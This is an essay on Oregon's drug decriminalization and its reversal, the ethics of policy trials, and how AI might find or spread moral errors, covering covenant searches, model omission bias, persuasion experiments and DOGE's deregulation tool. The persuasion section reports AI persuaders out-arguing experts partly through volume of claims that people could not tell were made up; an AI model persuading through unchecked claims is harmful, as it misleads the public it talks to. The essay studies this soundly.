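Oregon's decriminalization of drugs shows how much can go wrong with a reform that many people called an experiment. In November 2020, 58 percent of voters approved Measure 110, according to Gazeta's *O que levou ao fim de experimento para descriminalizar drogas pesadas*. From February 2021, police fined people $100 for carrying small amounts of heroin, methamphetamine or fentanyl instead of arresting them. The measure also redirected millions of dollars to treatment, housing and other services, because its supporters regarded addiction as an illness and punishment as harmful and unjust.

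Most of the money for services did not arrive until after August 2022, eighteen months after the law took effect. Meanwhile, overdose deaths rose 41 percent within a year, compared with 13 percent nationally, according to Scientific American, and people used drugs openly on Portland's streets. Brookings (2024) attributes the collapse in public support to worsening drug problems, disorder and crime, with no sign that more people were getting treatment. By August 2023, 64 percent of poll respondents wanted to repeal at least part of the measure. In the spring of 2024 the state made possession a misdemeanor again, punishable by up to six months in jail (Brown University, 2024). The change took effect that September, ending about three and a half years of decriminalization.

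### The dispute over overdose deaths

Oregon decriminalized drugs just as fentanyl, a synthetic opioid up to 50 times as strong as heroin, was taking over its drug supply. Fentanyl had spread across the United States from east to west, raising deaths wherever it arrived. To separate the law's effect on deaths from fentanyl's, researchers have to estimate how many people would have died if Oregon had kept its old law.

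Spencer (2022), in *Does decriminalization cause more drug overdose deaths?*, compared Oregon with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other states chosen to match Oregon's earlier death rates. Oregon had 181 more overdose deaths in 2021 than this comparison predicted, an increase of 23 percent. Another team, whose work NYU Langone publicized, found no rise in deaths attributable to decriminalization in its first year. A companion study found that arrests for possession fell sharply and arrests for violent crime did not rise.

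Zoorob, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Drug Decriminalization, Fentanyl, and Fatal Overdoses in Oregon*, added a year of data and adjusted for the spread of fentanyl, measured by the share of drug samples sent to police laboratories that contained it. That share jumped in Oregon in the first half of 2021. Without the adjustment, Oregon had 1.83 more deaths per 100,000 people in each half-year than predicted, or roughly 310 over two years. With the adjustment, the effect disappeared, and the estimate ranged from 289 fewer deaths to 117 more. Fentanyl surged at about the same time in the four states bordering Oregon, so it would probably have spread in Oregon regardless of the law.

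Hall, Hansen and Matsuzawa (2026), in *Did Drug Decriminalization Increase Overdoses*, reached the opposite conclusion with data through 2023. They estimate 1,186 excess deaths in Oregon over three years and 1,895 in Washington, where a court struck down the possession law in February 2021. They also object to adjusting for the share of police drug samples that contain fentanyl, because decriminalization can raise that share without any change in the drug supply. Suppose police send a laboratory 100 samples a year, 20 of which contain fentanyl. After possession becomes legal, officers seize fewer other drugs and send the same 20 samples with fentanyl but only 40 without it. The share rises from 20 to 33 percent, and a model that adjusts for it will wrongly attribute deaths caused by decriminalization to fentanyl.

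According to City Journal's *No, Seriously, Decriminalizing Drugs Kills People*, the effect reappears when Hall and colleagues measure fentanyl per person or as a share of opioids, and also when they add a year to Zoorob's method. They found no comparable excess in California, Nevada or Idaho. The article says this should end the debate, but Reason's *Did decriminalizing drugs lead to more deaths in Washington and Oregon?* (2026) quotes Hansen as saying that he and his co-authors "do not end any debate". He said that most of the rise in deaths in Washington and Oregon came from fentanyl, and that the paper estimates how much worse decriminalization made it.

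Washington's estimated excess deaths are hard to attribute to the change in the law, because most of them came after the legislature made possession a misdemeanor again in July 2021. However, arrests had fallen sharply and the new law encouraged police to refer people to services instead, so the state may have been closer to decriminalization in practice than in law.

Gilmour, Dhungel and colleagues (2026), in *Estimated effect of decriminalization on opioid overdose mortality rates in Oregon, USA*, found that Oregon's opioid deaths began rising in December 2019, more than a year before Measure 110 took effect. They found no significant difference between Oregon and its neighbours afterwards, but with so few states to compare, a real effect could have been too small to detect. Reason's *No, a New Study Does Not 'Lay To Rest' the Debate* (2026) points out that deaths per person rose at least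 as much between 2019 and 2023 in Alaska and West Virginia, neither of which decriminalized drugs. This shows that fentanyl could cause such a surge without decriminalization, but not that it did so in Oregon.

Fentanyl probably caused most of the rise in deaths, and decriminalization may have added to it. The hope that decriminalization would quickly reduce deaths was wrong.

### Whether the reversal was a correction

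Oregon had about 1,800 overdose deaths in 2023, more than 1,500 in 2024 and about 1,100 in 2025, according to preliminary figures in Jefferson Public Radio's *Overdose deaths in Oregon drop second year in a row* (2026). This 39 percent fall in two years doesn't by itself show that recriminalization reduced deaths, because deaths also fell in many states without a new law. National deaths have fallen from nearly 108,000 a year to nearly 70,000, or about 35 percent, according to Sporer and Glover's *25 Years Of Drug Decriminalization In Portugal* (2026).

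If the estimate by Hall and colleagues is right, Measure 110 caused nearly 400 deaths a year, and it is hard to see how sparing people arrests could outweigh that. The measure as Oregon ran it would then be an error of commission, and repeal would have corrected it. If Zoorob and colleagues are right, repeal saved few or no lives. Those who think it wrong to punish people for an addiction can then say that Oregon restored an old wrong, which is an error of commission in the other direction. Webster (2026) argues against the reversal in *Recriminalizing drugs won’t fix Oregon’s overdose crisis*. The drug policy researcher Brandon del Pozo, one of Zoorob's co-authors, told the BBC that Oregon had not had enough time to test the kind of decriminalization that looks promising.

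The reform may also have been badly timed. Portugal spent about two years preparing before it decriminalized drug possession in 2001, while Oregon removed the penalties before the services existed and in the same months that fentanyl arrived. Decriminalization with good treatment might have worked, but Oregon hardly tried it. The legislature's decision to restore penalties is therefore easier to defend than the claim that it left drug users better off. The existing version of the reform was failing, and legislators had little reason to expect a better one soon. But they could also have kept the reform and spent the money faster.

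As a trial, Measure 110 was easy to reverse but very hard to learn from. It applied to the whole state at once, which left no counties without the law for comparison. Oregon would have learned more by choosing at random which counties went first and starting each one only once its treatment services were open. Fentanyl would have reached the early and late counties at about the same time, so a lasting difference in deaths between them would have been evidence that the law caused it.

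The repeal started something closer to a trial. The state offered counties money for "deflection", meaning treatment instead of court for people caught with drugs, and let each county design its own programme. Willamette Week's *The Solution to Multnomah County’s Struggles With Compulsory Drug Rehab* (2026) reports that 28 of the 36 counties joined. Multnomah County, which includes most of Portland, spent $3.8 million converting a warehouse into a centre where police could bring people. Neighbouring Washington County prosecuted people who did not engage, and spent $1,000 on cheap phones so that counsellors could reach them when a treatment bed came free.

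Washington County got more people into treatment than Multnomah County, which has since moved toward Washington County's approach. Some of the difference in results may come from Multnomah's more severe overdose problem. It had 448 overdose deaths in a year and Washington County had 76, which is more than four times as many per person. Counties also chose whether to take part, so comparing the 28 that joined with the eight that refused would not show much about the effects of deflection.

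### What a trial can miss

A trial reform relieves some people while others are still wronged. This is tolerable if there is real doubt about whether the practice is wrong. That defense fails for slavery, which was so close to certainly wrong that there was nothing to test, and an enslaved man in Georgia gained nothing from the freedom of a man in Vermont. A trial can also become a polite way to refuse most of the people with a claim. One check is whether any result would persuade the cautious side to extend the reform, since if none would, the trial only delays it.

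Effects also spill across borders. If one province bans boxing, promoters will move their fights to the next one, and researchers will see fewer injuries in the first province and more in the second. If every fight moved and the provinces are of similar size, comparing them would make the ban look about twice as effective as it was in the first province, and would hide that injuries had not fallen nationwide. Advocates of polycentricity accept that some larger government has to limit such harms and share the results.

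Some effects take a generation to appear. People who grew up under a norm may keep following it out of conscience for years after it lapses, so a five-year trial can make abandoning the norm look harmless. Benefits can also be slow to appear. Zoorob and colleagues suggest that people may have learned from fifty years of criminal penalties not to call an ambulance for an overdose, and nobody knows how long they would take to unlearn that. A trial of drug laws might need to last ten years, and a trial of new rules about raising children might need thirty, which is so long that it would hardly count as a trial.

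A temporary reform can also acquire defenders who make it hard to reverse, as they would a permanent one. Willamette Week's *After Anemic Early Results, Multnomah County Updated Its Program* (2026) reports that the county's deflection centre received only one or two people a day on average, and that very few of those who entered the programme got the services it was supposed to require. The county has nevertheless hired a new contractor and is building a permanent centre, due to open in 2027. Officials say that programmes often start badly and improve, which may be true, but they could say the same of a programme that was never going to work. A trial is more likely to end when it should if someone outside the programme decides in advance what would count as failure.

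### Who bears the risk

In *Social experimentation in an unjust world* (2023), Barrett and Buchanan defend social experiments because they can resolve uncertainty both about how to reach a goal and about which goals are worth pursuing. They also warn that experiments may not produce relevant information, that the most informative ones may never take place, that people may not use the results well, and that the risks may be unacceptable. Injustice can make all four problems worse, and they think experimentation may even set a society back where injustice is severe.

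Compulsory sterilization in the United States fits this warning. States copied a law that one of them had tried first, which is how polycentric learning is supposed to work. But the people who were sterilized did not judge the results. They were often poor, confined to institutions and unable to object effectively. States could therefore observe each other for decades and still count each operation as a success. No powerful sponsor backed a study that might have shown the victims' side, such as one asking them years later what they had lost.

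Barrett holds that some experiments are impermissible, for instance because they impose severe risks on people who do not accept them voluntarily, or because their burdens fall systematically on disadvantaged groups. Measure 110 raises both concerns, because if it increased deaths, most of those who died had addictions, while most of the voters who approved it did not.

Applied strictly, though, Barrett's restriction would protect bad laws. Drug users did not volunteer for criminal penalties either, and the costs of those penalties also fell on a disadvantaged group. It seems fairer to compare the risks of a trial with the risks the same people already bear, and to give their views more weight than anyone else's. Barrett and Buchanan recommend reducing the injustices that make experiments unreliable, rather than ending experiments in unjust societies. In Oregon, that would have meant at least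 opening the treatment centres before changing the law, and asking drug users as well as voters what was going wrong.

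## AI as a means of finding moral errors sooner

Oregon's Measure 110 ran for about three and a half years, and researchers still disagree about how many deaths it caused. Moral questions often take much longer to settle. People may live with a wrong rule for generations before anyone objects, and then argue about it for decades. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, read and write far faster than people do, so they might shorten both periods.

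Faster inquiry can make immediate reform harder to justify. In the top row of the boxing table, the threshold for an immediate ban is 0.67. If AI cut the debate from five years to one, the threshold would rise to 0.91, because waiting would do less harm. If AI also helped the country discover and repeal a mistaken ban in two years instead of ten, the threshold would return to 0.67, but each error would do only a fifth as much harm.

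The model also measures delay only from the point when somebody raises the question. For a rule that nobody has challenged, the longest delay comes before that point, and a tool for detecting errors could make the most difference there.

### Four routes to earlier detection

AI could help find some moral errors sooner by comparing what a society does with what it claims to believe. A country's laws might treat a twelve-year-old as too immature to sign a contract or choose which parent to live with, but mature enough to stand trial for assault. Different committees may have written these laws in different decades, and a language model could compare them in an afternoon. The inconsistency would need explaining, but the country may have a good reason to treat the two cases differently. If it doesn't, it could either raise the age of criminal responsibility or let twelve-year-olds sign contracts,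 and the comparison doesn't show which is right. This method also misses any wrong that a society's principles endorse, such as slavery in a society that professed white supremacy.

AI can also search records for wrongs that persist after a decision to end them. When a legislature abolishes a rule, it rarely finds every statute, form and contract that repeats the rule.

The third route is to use AI to read complaints at scale. Suppose 100 prisons each receive 500 complaints a year, and four at each prison describe guards withholding insulin as a punishment. No single office would notice much of a pattern, but a model that read all 50,000 complaints could pick out the 400. This might partly correct for the way victims of a bad rule go unheard, since officials could no longer claim they had no time to listen. But the model would miss those who don't complain. Prisoners who fear retaliation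 write nothing, animals cannot write, and a woman who has come to accept a norm that harms her may see nothing to complain about. Organized campaigns could also use AI to produce thousands of complaints.

A model can construct moral arguments for people to judge. Bentham kept his essays on sodomy private partly because publishing them would have endangered his reputation. Anyone can now ask a chatbot for the strongest case against an existing rule without putting their name to it. People can assess that case even if the model has poor moral judgment, just as a chemist can test a compound without trusting whoever proposed it.

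People still have to judge an AI's moral arguments for themselves, however. Landes, Francis and Everett distinguish people who change their minds because an AI's reasons convince them, which can help them grow morally, from people who defer to it, in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*. It may be hard to tell which has happened. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 American adults rated moral explanations written by GPT-3.5-turbo as more morally correct and trustworthy than those written by other participants. These ratings measure how convincing an explanation is, and a bad argument can also be convincing.

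### Racial covenants in Santa Clara County

Santa Clara County, California, has used a language model to search its property records for racial covenants, clauses that prohibit people of certain races from buying or living on a piece of land. One deed from 1940 barred anyone "not of the Caucasian Race" from living on the property except as a servant. The US Supreme Court made the covenants unenforceable in 1948, and the Fair Housing Act made them illegal in 1968. But covenants pass from owner to owner with the land, so the words stayed in the records.

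For about twenty years, California let homeowners apply to have a racial covenant removed, but Santa Clara County received only a handful of applications. In 2021 the state told all 58 counties to find the covenants themselves and redact them. Santa Clara County has about 84 million pages of property records. In a pilot, two staff members read 89,000 pages and found roughly 400 covenants. At their pace of a minute a page, reading the whole archive would take one person nearly 160 years of continuous work.

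*AI for Scaling Legal Reform* (Surani, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Stanford and Princeton worked with the county to speed this up. They collected 3,801 pages that people had checked for covenants, trained a small, freely available language model on about four fifths of them, and tested it on 739 of the rest. The model found 99.4 percent of the covenants and flagged no page wrongly. A keyword search wrongly flagged 28.9 percent of the pages without covenants, partly because words such as "white" also appear in surnames and street names.

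The model then went through 5.2 million pages from before 1980 in six days for $258. The researchers estimate that the same work would have taken one person about 86,700 hours and cost $1.4 million. Los Angeles County, by comparison, hired a private firm to do its own search over seven years for $8 million.

The model mistakenly flagged some clauses from the 1970s that prohibited racial discrimination, because their wording was similar to that of racial covenants and its training pages had included no such clauses. The researchers removed most of these errors by ignoring any flag with a confidence score below 75 percent. They then checked 200 of the remaining flags and found two errors. In all, they identified about 7,500 deeds with racial covenants. The county's lawyers must approve each redaction, and they had confirmed more than 4,500 of the covenants when Surani and colleagues published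 their results.

Americans had already settled the moral question, so the model only had to recognize a type of clause that courts and legislatures had condemned decades before the search began. Its success is good evidence that AI can speed up a slow search, but very little evidence that it can identify wrongs nobody has condemned.

The remaining wrong was also fairly mild, since no court would enforce the clauses. Surani and colleagues acknowledge that some people would rather spend the money on housing reform. The legal scholar Carol Rose objects that deleting covenants in bulk erases history, and compares it to Stalin deleting his rival Bukharin. The county keeps an unredacted copy of every deed, which seems a good answer to her objection. The search has added to the history by showing that ten developers were apparently responsible for about a third of the covenants, and that the city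 of San Jose owned a cemetery that sold plots for white people only. The researchers estimate that covenants applied to one in four properties in the county in 1950.

### Models that prefer inaction

A model would need something like moral judgment to find wrongs that people have not yet condemned. Early evidence was discouraging, because language models seemed to have a stronger form of the omission bias that leads people to keep old rules.

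Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave 22 dilemmas to several models and to 285 Americans. In the nine dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, the models were more altruistic than the people. In the other thirteen, which included whether to allow medically assisted suicide, the models usually favoured inaction, and more strongly than people did. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, adds that when a controversial legal change would have benefited public health, the models were more likely than people to recommend keeping the existing law. A model with that tendency, if used to find moral errors, would overlook errors of omission in particular.

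Most of the models were also biased toward answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. Both biases also appeared in everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. Cheung and her co-authors then compared versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained further as a chatbot had strong biases, while the version without that training did not. If chatbot training is the cause, companies may be able to train the biases out.

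According to Dolan, the four models in the first experiment were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, none newer than 2024. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models, including some later ones, on 218 dilemmas, each in two versions. In one, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend in the car knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version the friend waits for the driver's instruction, and in the second he will kill the deer unless the driver stops him. Someone who thinks the deer should die would answer yes to giving the instruction and no to stopping the friend. A model that answers no both times prefers inaction whether or not the deer dies.

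The share of dilemmas in which a model answered no both times ranged from 6 percent for GPT-4o to 55 percent for Gemma-3-12B, a small model from Google. It was 12 percent for Grok 4.3, 18 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25 percent for GLM-4.6. In each of the three model families that Lee and colleagues compared, the larger model had the lower rate.

These figures probably exaggerate how often the bias appears in ordinary dilemmas. Lee and colleagues had a model play five philosophers with different moral theories, and kept only the dilemmas on which the philosophers disagreed. For five of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate averaged 17 percent on these dilemmas but under 8 percent on a random sample of all of them. Nobody gave the same questions to people, so the results do not show whether newer models are still more biased than humans.

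Lee and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias in eight of the models. When they asked the models to reason step by step, the average rate of bias toward inaction fell from 30 to 14 percent. But the models also answered yes to both versions in 14 percent of dilemmas instead of 6, so part of the bias toward inaction had become a bias toward action. In another method, which resembled the reversal test, each model gave a tentative answer, imagined the same situation with the default reversed, and answered again. This raised the average rate of bias toward inaction to 57 percent. Lee and colleagues suspect that after a model answers in favour of inaction, its further reasoning tends to rationalize that answer.

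Neither study includes the most capable models available in the autumn of 2026. If greater size reduces omission bias in all model families, these models should have less of it, but three families are too few to establish that it does.

Biased advice does harm only if people follow it. Maier told Dolan that his team had not studied how users respond. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) describes an experiment with 3,793 British and American adults, in which AI advice could reduce people's biases, depending on the bias and on how the AI presented its advice. The experiment covered biases such as the reluctance to abandon something because of money already spent, but not omission bias, where the AI's advice is likely to be skewed.

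### Listing reasons and weighing them

To detect moral errors, an AI system also has to identify the considerations for and against a rule. MoReBench, a test Chiu and colleagues published in 2025, measures this using moral dilemmas. For each dilemma, philosophers listed points that a good analysis should make, and an automated judge checks how many of them appear in a model's answer. On 100 of the dilemmas, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 68 and 72 percent.

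Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that these scores underrate the models, because a coherent essay need not mention every relevant point. They gave the models the philosophers' own task of listing the relevant points. The three models' lists covered 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' points. In a larger comparison of eleven models, on dilemmas chosen to favour the philosophers, the philosophers missed more than twice as many of the models' points as the models missed of theirs.

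This is encouraging for using AI to construct arguments, since that only requires a model to suggest considerations. It is weaker evidence that models have good judgment. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, covered 86 percent of the philosophers' points, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The exercise therefore seems to measure whether a model can list relevant points, not whether it can weigh them. Zhu and Lazar also distinguish writing a list from giving a well-organized answer.

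Language models also did the grading. GPT-5.4 helped decide which points were missing from which lists, and its own lists had the best ratio of the eleven models. Its lists may have been the best, but a result it helped grade isn't enough to show that.

Other researchers doubt that models' moral judgments are stable enough to mean much. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" strongly affected models' responses. Zhu and Lazar cite work by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' judgments by more than 30 percent, even in fairly clear cases. Anyone using a model to look for moral errors should therefore ask each question in several ways and discard any finding that depends on the wording.

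Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, is more sceptical. He argues that current models do not reason morally, because they cannot work out for themselves which principles they should follow. This hardly matters for a search through old deeds, since a model can find the relevant ones without reasoning morally. It matters more when a society's principles are at fault, since finding that kind of error means revising them. Even then, a model could be useful if it produced an argument that led people to make the revision.

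### One flag in three

Suppose a society uses AI to examine 1,000 of its norms, 50 of which are wrong. If the AI flags 90 percent of the wrong norms and 10 percent of the sound ones, it flags 45 wrong norms and 95 sound ones. Only about a third of the flags are correct, because sound norms are so much more common.

| Norms that are wrong | Wrong norms caught | Sound norms flagged | Flags that are right |
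|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 32% |
| 5% | 100% | 10% | 34% |
| 5% | 90% | 1% | 83% |
| 20% | 90% | 10% | 69% |

Catching every wrong norm would barely improve the result, as the second row shows. Flagging fewer sound norms would help much more. A society that wants to rely on such a detector should therefore worry less about the wrong norms the detector misses than about how often it flags harmless ones.

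A detector can still be useful even if two out of three of its flags are wrong. People would have to study 140 norms instead of 1,000, and only 5 of the 860 unflagged norms would be wrong. But a flag would raise the probability that a norm is wrong only from 0.05 to 0.32. That is below every threshold in the boxing table, so a flag usually justifies an inquiry rather than a reform.

The racial covenants project came close to this problem. About seven in ten of the test pages contained a covenant, compared with fewer than two in a thousand documents in the county's archive. The test included only about 200 pages without one. A detector that wrongly flagged 1 percent of such pages would have had a better than one in ten chance of raising no false alarms on the test, but it would have raised about 52,000 in the archive, seven times the number of deeds that had covenants. The researchers could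 be confident that their model was much better than this only because they checked a sample of its flags from the archive.

Nobody can do the same for moral norms in general, because there is no agreed list of correct answers. The 5, 90 and 10 percent in the example are guesses, and a society using a real detector would not know its true figures either.

### Agreement among copies

Asking a model again, or asking a thousand copies of it, may do little to confirm a flag, because copies have the same training and tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a model raises 45 correct flags and 95 false ones, so that 32 percent are right. If a second copy repeats 95 percent of the correct flags and 90 percent of the false ones, about 43 correct flags and 86 false ones remain, and the share that are right rises only to 33 percent. If the second detector were equally accurate but made its mistakes independently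 of the first, about 40 correct flags and 10 false ones would remain, and the share would rise to 81 percent.

Models from different companies probably fall somewhere in between. They learn from much of the same text, and their developers use similar methods to turn them into chatbots. Cheung and colleagues tested models from three companies and found that they had the same bias toward inaction.

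A check on AI models is independent to the extent that its mistakes would have different causes from theirs. Suppose several models flag the practice of jailing defendants who cannot afford bail, on the grounds that most of them would return for trial if released. Court records from places that release such defendants would test the factual claim. Interviews with people who had been jailed would add evidence, provided the models neither chose the interviewees nor summarized their answers. Testing the reform in a few randomly chosen counties would be even better.

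Facts alone may not settle whether the practice is wrong. People with different moral outlooks, such as a libertarian, a socialist and a Catholic priest, could each judge the case. They should do so before reading the models' arguments, which would otherwise account for some of their agreement. If people who usually disagree reach the same verdict for different reasons, that is much stronger evidence than many identical answers from the models.

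Researchers could also test whether AI can detect moral errors by training a model only on texts written before 1750, which contain little organized opposition to slavery. If the model flagged slavery as wrong but did not flag most harmless customs, that would be evidence that it could find moral errors before they were widely recognized. But researchers would have to grade it by present-day views of which old norms were wrong, so the test would not reveal any mistakes the model shares with those views.

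### From finding a wrong to ending it

Detecting a wrong earlier does not help much if people already know about it. Earlier detection would have done little to end duelling, footbinding or slavery, where the obstacles were the stigma of refusing a duel, the marriage market and the wealth of slave owners.

People also kept using racial covenants after they were condemned. The number of new ones fell by nearly 75 percent after the Supreme Court's decision in 1948, but some sellers in Santa Clara County kept writing them into deeds through the 1950s and 1960s. In 2024, the AI search shortened the delay in finding covenants by producing thousands of deeds in six days, but lawyers then had to review the deeds one at a time, which caused another delay. Removing the words does not help the families whom the covenants kept out, or the children who might have inherited those houses.

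AI is therefore most useful when a wrong persists because nobody has noticed it or because searching for it takes too much work. It might help a little with known wrongs too. Where people privately object to a custom but assume their neighbours support it, a model could analyse thousands of anonymous interviews and show them how many others agree, as the pledges against footbinding did.

Many old laws stay in force through inattention. AI could also help with this by regularly giving legislators a list of suspect laws. But if two thirds of the laws on the list turned out to be sound, legislators might soon stop reading it.

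## AI and the spread of mistaken reforms

Legislators who act on an AI's list of suspect laws without studying the laws will abolish good ones, though ignoring the list leaves bad laws standing. AI could also spread mistaken reforms by changing what the public believes, and it may help a society make mistakes faster than it helps the society notice them.

### Persuasion at scale

AI systems can now persuade people in written conversation better than skilled human persuaders can. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with an AI or a person who tried to raise that rating, without being told which. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes.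 A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more. Forty-three of them then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still outperformed them by 4.1 points.

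The AI's advantage seems to come from quantity. It averaged 294 words a reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at telling when their partner was making things up.

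This is a problem for moral reform because public argument is supposed to separate good proposals from bad ones. If AI makes every case for reform look stronger by the same amount, that has the same effect as lowering the standard of proof. In the earlier example of 100 challenged rules, the society might reform 12 more wrong rules but also 12 more sound ones, without anyone deciding to be less careful. Defenders of the old rules can use AI too, which would cancel some of the effect. But the outcome would then depend more on which side had the better model and the larger budget, and less on which side was right.

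When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is more reassuring about public opinion than about law, because a law can outlast the opinion that produced it. Suppose a referendum is heading for defeat by 52 percent to 48, and a campaign's AI talks to a tenth of the opponents just before the vote. In the experiments, 48 percent of opponents who talked to an AI switched sides. At that rate the proposal would pass with about 50.5 percent. Most of those who switched might drift back within a year, but, as Freitas-Groff found, laws that pass narrowly usually stay in force.

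A real campaign would do worse than this, because voters are not paid to sit through a 14-minute conversation, and some of the 48 percent might have changed sides anyway. Talking to an AI can also change what people do. In another experiment, people who talked to an AI gave Save the Children 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than the control group, while people who talked to professional canvassers gave 7 pence more. Neither effect was detectable in a new donation about four and a half months later.

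### One mistake in many places

Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots every week, and a few companies supply most of those chatbots. A flaw in a popular model can therefore mislead thousands of cities or ministers at once, whereas a bad adviser used to mislead only one.

Suppose 100 cities are considering a reform that is a mistake. If each city asks a different adviser, and each adviser independently has a 10 percent chance of recommending it, about ten cities will adopt it, and anyone can compare them with the cities that keep the old rule. If every city asks the same AI model, there is a 90 percent chance that no city adopts the reform and a 10 percent chance that all of them do. The expected number of cities that adopt it is ten either way. But if all 100 adopt it, no city is left for comparison, so the failure takes longer to recognize, and the people who knew how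 to run the old arrangement may retire before anyone wants it back.

A good enough model might still be worth using. A model with a 2 percent chance of error would cut the expected number of mistaken cities from ten to two. Using it would do more expected harm only if a mistake shared by all the cities did more than five times as much harm per city as an isolated one. Nobody has measured that ratio, and it must vary a great deal. Cities could reverse a shared mistake about library fines at almost any time, but a shared mistake about how to raise children in state care could harm a generation of children in every city.

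The shared error could be deliberate. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could bias contests of persuasion by choosing which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to the models.

### Opinion that feeds on itself

Chatbots learn partly from their users, and users learn from chatbots. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop can fix a whole population on a false belief. In their mathematical model, many people estimate an unknown quantity from repeated noisy measurements. An AI combines everyone's estimates and reports the result back to them. Each person treats the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own estimate, so they count their own opinion twice and become more confident. The AI's next report includes these more confident estimates, and people count them again.

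Whether the group finds the truth depends on the product of the number of users, how far the AI trusts each user, and how far each user trusts the AI. Trust of 1 means taking someone's stated confidence at face value, and trust of 0 means ignoring them. Everyone eventually reaches the truth if the product is 1 or less, but above 1 the group settles on a false answer, however many measurements people take. With 100 users, this happens when trust in each direction is just over 0.1. With a million, trust just over 0.001 would be enough, though Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

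They also looked for the loop in 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. They measured how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages were. Variety fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. After each of three model updates, the trend turned downward on their main measure, though one of these results was weaker on other measures. Among the most active 1 percent of users, all six measures of variety fell with updates, but only two falls were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they do not know why the drops occurred.

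The measure also tracks the topics people wrote about, not their conclusions, so a thousand users who disagreed about one subject would count as uniform. Fact-checking and fresh experience also counteract the feedback loop. The mathematics shows that a population could lock itself into a false belief without anyone lying, but not that chatbot users are doing so.

Such a loop would entrench old prejudices as readily as new mistakes. If it formed after a mistaken reform, the people who ought to notice the failure would keep hearing that the reform was sound, and their own earlier enthusiasm, repeated back to them, would seem like independent agreement. If it formed before a good reform, it could keep people from considering that reform at all.

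### Half of all federal rules

In July 2025, the Washington Post reported that the US DOGE Service, a cost-cutting body set up under President Trump, was using an AI tool to review about 200,000 federal regulations (excerpted in Public Citizen's *WaPo*). A presentation dated July 1 estimated that about 100,000 of the rules could be eliminated, mostly through the automated tool with some staff feedback, and the goal was to do so by the first anniversary of Trump's inauguration. According to Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*, DOGE expected an agency to finish its list of rules to eliminate in under four weeks.

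Most of these rules are technical, and repealing them would not be a moral reform. But some protect people from wrongs. For example, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), where DOGE introduced a version of the tool called SweetREX, bans sex discrimination in mortgage assistance.

FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes the planned review process, based on records that the legal group Democracy Forward obtained. The tool would recommend keeping, deleting or partly deleting each rule, lawyers would check the recommendations, and agency staff would make the final decision. But the written instructions made elimination "the default case", and staff who disagreed had to enter their reasons in a spreadsheet. According to Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026), DOGE directed the tool at rules that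 imposed costs on private businesses, limited innovation or used racial classifications.

DOGE's approach reversed Chesterton's fence. The reformer only had to ask whether Congress required the rule and what it cost, and anyone who knew the rule's purpose had to speak up to save it. The approach also gave deletion some of the advantage that status quo bias usually gives an existing rule.

Speed made it harder for staff to object. Thubron reports in *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* that HUD used the tool to make decisions on 1,083 sections of its regulations in under two weeks, or more than 100 every working day. One HUD employee, quoted in The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Use AI to Delete Hundreds of Federal Regulations*, said the AI had made several errors about whether a rule's language went beyond the statute. A HUD spokesperson said the aim was to add to staff's judgment, not to replace it.

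The target of 100,000 was also a problem because a quota sets how many rules to flag before the reviewer looks at the evidence. Suppose a fifth of the 200,000 rules deserved to go. Even a perfect tool could then find only 40,000 of them, so a list of 100,000 would include at least 60,000 rules that should stay.

The project has some merit, because many rules survive only because nobody has looked at them in decades. Forcing agencies to look would be useful, and AI makes it affordable. FedScoop's *Republican lawmakers look to AI for agency rules review* (2026) describes a bill, introduced in the House in January 2026, that would have the government review its rules with AI every year and leave each agency to decide what to do about the ones it flags. The bill would keep the review without the project's presumption that rules should be cut, and its supporters say they do not want automatic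 cuts.

The mass deletion does not seem to have happened on schedule. In July 2026 the administration reported completing 752 deregulatory actions since the previous October and planned 702 more, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Trump ramps up war on regulations with 702 cuts in pipeline*. One action can remove many rules, so these figures are not directly comparable with 100,000. It is also unclear whether HUD has rescinded any rule because of SweetREX.

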